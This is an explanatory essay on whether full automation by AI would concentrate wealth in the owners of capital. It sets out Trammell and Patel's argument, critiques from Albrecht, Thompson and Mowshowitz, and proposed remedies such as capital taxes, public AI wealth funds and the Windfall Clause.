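Fierce competition could leave the owners of AI companies with little profit, but other owners would gain. In Restrepo's model, a company that only designs AI earns nothing, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. Cheap AI makes chips, factories and power stations more productive, and their owners collect much of what employers used to pay in wages. Competition spreads this money among more owners, but none of it goes to people who own nothing.

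Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that wealth would then go on concentrating for generations. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

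### Hammers and hands

In the past, capital and labour were complements, so each was worth more when there was plenty of the other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich built more machines, each machine earned less and the workers who ran them earned more, which kept inequality from spiralling. Full automation would make capital and labour substitutes, because a robot that needs no operator stays useful however many other robots there are.

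Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. If σ is constant, growth in capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share by

(new capital per worker ÷ old capital per worker)^(1 − 1/σ).

The table starts from a capital share of 40 percent and holds technology fixed.

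| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share after capital per worker doubles | After it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 25% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 49% | 87% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 57% | 98.5% |

New technology has kept giving workers more machines to use, and capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that if machines could already replace workers, every improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

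Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every product or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, even for high wages, but labor's share of income would approach zero.

### Two families

Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent.

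The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which is useless for making or running robots. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a typical house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less.

Differences in saving would widen the gap. Suppose two families each own $1 million of capital that earns 10 percent a year. One saves 90 percent of that income, so its wealth grows by 9 percent a year, while the other saves 50 percent and its wealth grows by 5 percent.

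| Years | Thrifty family | Spending family | Ratio | Ratio if the thrifty family earns 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | $8.6 million | $3.4 million | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 50 | $74 million | $11.5 million | 6.5 | 14.7 |
| 100 | $5.5 billion | $132 million | 42 | 216 |

At first the thrifty family consumes only a fifth as much as the other, but after 43 years it consumes more while still saving 90 percent. Full automation removes a check on this inequality that existed in the old economy, where the family's growing capital would have lowered returns and raised the wages of people with less capital.

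The last column shows the effect of a higher return, which rich families might get from investments closed to small savers. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise to firms having more of their value in technology they keep secret. Large investors can afford to investigate such a firm, so they will pay more for its shares than the public would. Some of the gains from new firms go to founders and early employees, whose fortunes displace old ones. If the entrepreneurs were machines that existing owners had bought, those gains would go to the existing owners instead.

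The premise about private markets is weaker than the one about saving. When Patel interviewed Trammell and Imas in June 2026, Trammell guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier, partly because AI could reduce the paperwork of going public. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and Anthropic did in November. But it was worth $1.5 trillion by then, so small savers had missed most of its growth. Even with equal returns, the ratio in the example reaches 6.5.

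### Countries that own little

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. The poorest countries had many poorly equipped workers, so imported machines and methods raised output quickly. Under full automation, having many workers would no longer attract investment in machines. Income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. If one country owned $200,000 of capital per person, another owned $10,000, and both grew at the same rate, the first would still be 20 times as rich after 50 years.

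Natural resources would help only a few countries. Resource income makes up about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own much of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

In the interview with Patel, Trammell advised poor countries to start buying shares in the AI supply chain now, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' savings. Imas thought a broad index of shares might be enough if open models stayed six to nine months behind the best ones, because companies everywhere could then use AGI. Such an index would miss the gains if a few private firms kept them. Trammell also suggested retraining workers in case AGI takes a long time to arrive.

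### Would people still pay other people?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that human work would lose its value. He notes that farming employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and 1 percent two centuries later, and that people moved into better-paid work nobody had foreseen. Even if machines did all of today's jobs, he argues, people would want some things because a person had made them. His examples are art, podcasts and courtship, where a flawless gift from a robot would impress nobody. He also finds it inconsistent to assume that people will keep envying those who have more but will stop wanting one another's work.

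An experiment that Imas described to Patel partly supports this view. Participants bid their own money for an art print. When they believed the print was unique, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. The human-made print lost much of its value if there were 500 copies, but the price of the AI print stayed the same. People seem to pay for a connection with the artist, which is hard to mass-produce. The same preference could preserve doctors' jobs even if machines did most of the work, provided patients would pay extra to hear a diagnosis from a doctor.

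Trammell replied by imagining a Mongolian economist centuries ago who knew only a few products, such as horses, yogurt and yurts. The economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough of these and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new machine-made things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects this to happen again, though he said it could go either way.

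The two families suggest another limit. Suppose all their consumption spending went to human workers, while machines built all the new machines. Human workers would receive 30 percent of the families' income at first but only 15 percent after 50 years, because most of the income would by then go to the family that spends a smaller share of it.

This requires some owners who never feel they have enough. Imas doubted that many people want wealth for its own sake. They usually want to be admired, and sooner or later they spend the money or give it away. Patel and Trammell answered that a few exceptions would be enough, because their wealth would outgrow everyone else's. In the past, heirs and foundations eventually spent such fortunes, but much longer lives or stricter trusts could prevent that.

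Thompson is probably right that some human jobs would survive, but that doesn't refute a claim about shares of wealth. A singer could live well on the spending of people who owned nearly everything. Thompson also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone's material wants were met. It wouldn't, but even if robots could make enough for everyone, some people might not be able to pay for it.

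### Would capital's share reach 100 percent?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share might rise to 70 or 80 percent but doubts it would reach 100. He argues that labour's share would vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital grew without limit.

Unlimited growth requires each additional machine, however many already exist, to earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. If machines lose 30 percent of their value each year and savers want 3 percent, each machine must earn at least 33 percent of its value a year. Albrecht considers 30 percent plausible for AI hardware, because better chips quickly make old ones obsolete. The rapid progress that helps machines replace workers therefore also makes them a worse investment.

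In the earlier economy of machines that make machines, owners earned 25 percent a year when 5 percent of the machines wore out each year. If 30 percent wore out each year, owners would earn nothing and growth would stop. But an obsolete chip still works, and the same savings will buy a better one next year. So obsolescence probably slows accumulation less than physical wear does.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that Albrecht misses the point, because Trammell and Patel assume that machines have already replaced labour. Restrepo's model suggests that both critics are partly wrong. In the model, machines and people are perfect substitutes, but workers' share of income approaches zero only as compute accumulates, so Albrecht is right to ask how far accumulation would go. Even if accumulation stopped with capital's share at 80 percent, families that save more could keep buying capital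 from those that save less.

### Would property rights survive?

Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from the premises, but he thinks they leave out the main danger. Trammell and Patel assume that people would remain the owners, control what AI does and have governments that enforce their claims. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would soon own most of it because they would be the best investors, and that if they couldn't, they would struggle to do business. He adds that rich groups without power have often had their property taken away.

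Trammell and Patel think voters could keep control of the state even if nobody needed their work, because power can also come from the ability to do damage, which might stay widely distributed. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that a state run largely by machines would have little to fear from biological weapons, and that a state that did fear its people would have reason to control them more tightly. The objection is strong, and a democracy that depended on such threats would hardly be safe.

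If Mowshowitz is right, the argument about inequality still holds under its assumptions but is a poor forecast. His objection also applies to the remedies, because someone has to enforce a tax or a citizen's right to dividends against whoever controls the AI.

He is less worried about inequality itself. He would happily be a thousand times richer in a world where other people owned galaxies, as long as they didn't use their wealth to gain power over him. He also thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, which is much easier than keeping wealth equal.

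### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want every country to tax capital, at rates that rise with wealth. In the example, an annual tax of 3.7 percent on the thrifty family's wealth would keep the two families equal. With a 1 percent tax, the thrifty family would still be 3.9 times as rich as the other after 50 years. Trammell and Patel would especially tax large inheritances, because people seem to care less about what they leave to heirs than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax would discourage less saving. Mowshowitz replies that there would be few inheritances to tax if medicine stopped the rich from dying.

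Albrecht's main objection is that workers would end up paying the tax through lower wages. Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and that owners save only if they earn 4 percent after tax. If the government takes half of all income from capital, capital has to earn 8 percent before tax. In a standard model,

output = constant × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6,

and if machines don't wear out, the return doubles only after the capital stock has shrunk by 69 percent. Output falls to 63 and wages to 38. The tax raises 12.6, so even if workers receive all of it, they have about 50 instead of 60.

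Real savers probably respond less strongly than those in the example, and the full loss would take many years to appear. The example still shows why a heavy capital tax is a risky way to help people who live on wages. This objection matters little once wages are a negligible part of people's income, though the tax would still slow growth.

A country that acted alone in taxing capital could also lose it. Suppose an investor with equal amounts in two countries puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent, that country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade, but at 100 percent it would take less than a year. Robot factories would not need a local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere. Large countries can now put pressure on tax havens, as the United States did with Switzerland in 2010. But a haven that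 attracted most of the world's machines might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. A worldwide agreement would stop capital from moving to avoid the tax, but as Albrecht points out, people could still avoid it by consuming their wealth instead of investing it.

Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid both problems, because nobody can move a field abroad or stop producing it. However, they could raise only about 5 percent of world income, or roughly $760 a year for each person if shared equally. Another option is a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that this wouldn't discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But the thrifty family would pay the tax on only a tenth of its income, so wealth would still concentrate.

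In the largest recent test of public support for a wealth tax, California voters rejected Proposition 40 in November 2026, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). The measure would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, with most of the money replacing lost federal funding for health care. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave, and Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had already started cutting ties with the state. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure but supports a national minimum tax, which would be harder to escape by moving.

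Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat California's proposed wealth tax (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*), and its supporters plan to try again in 2028. Voters also passed Proposition 42, a measure billionaires put on the ballot, which creates a new obstacle to wealth taxes (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). But the same voters approved a tax on high incomes (LAist, 2026, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*). These results are better evidence about politics than about how well a worldwide tax would work. A single 5 percent levy would also do little to stop wealth from concentrating. If the thrifty family paid it at the start, that family would be 6.2 times as rich as the other after 50 years, instead of 6.5 times.

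### Shares that citizens cannot sell

Imas would instead give everyone a stake in capital through a national wealth fund. Citizens would receive dividends but couldn't sell their shares. Alaska's Permanent Fund is a public fund that already pays residents. Imas told Patel that people who depend on a government payment are at the mercy of whoever is in power, while shareholders have a property right. He accepted that the fund would be too slow to help people who lose their jobs in the next six months, and that it might hold the wrong companies.

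Imas thinks a fund would discourage investment less than a tax on AI companies would, but this depends on how the government pays for the fund. Trammell suggested raising the money through a broad tax and then buying shares, rather than seizing part of a few famous companies. Buying shares in many kinds of company would make sense, because competition might mean that the returns go to owners of chips or robots instead of AI developers.

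The fund would also have to reinvest most of its earnings. Suppose it starts with half of all capital, capital earns 10 percent, and private owners save 90 percent of their income. If the fund paid out everything it earned, it would hold only 1.3 percent of all capital after 50 years, even with a ban on selling its shares. To keep its half, it could pay out only a tenth of its earnings.

In 2026, politicians from both main American parties took up the idea of public stakes in AI companies. In June, President Trump spoke of making the public partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares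 to a Public Wealth Fund. Anthropic was not taking part (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*).

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half the stock of the AI companies (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). In a survey, 69 percent of respondents supported making companies hand over that much stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

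| Proposal | Value of the stake | Value per American | Yearly dividend at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, valued at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | about $125 | about $6 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | about $20,000 | about $1,000 |

Even the larger dividend would not replace a wage, though it could grow with the companies. Cameron (2026) gives the $7 trillion figure in *Silicon Valley Socialism* and objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. In October, Cameron still described the AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion.

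Critics also question the companies' motives. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owned shares would lose money if it regulated the companies strictly or let them fail. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

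### The Windfall Clause

An AI company could also commit to donating a large part of any extremely large future profits, an arrangement called the Windfall Clause. Nick Bostrom first proposed it, and the Centre for the Governance of AI developed it in a 2020 report, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*.

A company could promise to pay out half of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output, a threshold of about $1.26 trillion. A profit of $60 billion, which would justify Anthropic's valuation at its IPO, would trigger no payment. If the company earned $3 trillion, it would owe about $870 billion, or roughly $105 for each person in the world. While such profits seem unlikely, a company gives up little expected profit by making the promise. The promise needs no new tax law, and it could help people in countries that have no AI companies to tax.

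The money would be hard to collect. A company that earned $3 trillion might be powerful enough to ignore its promise, or it could keep its profit below the threshold by spending more on growth. Rivals that had never signed would owe nothing. Someone would also have to decide who controlled the money, since a trust run by the company's managers could leave them with much of the power the clause is meant to share. Above all, the clause would raise nothing if competition kept every AI company's profit below the threshold, even if the owners of chips, robots and land were receiving nearly all the world's income.
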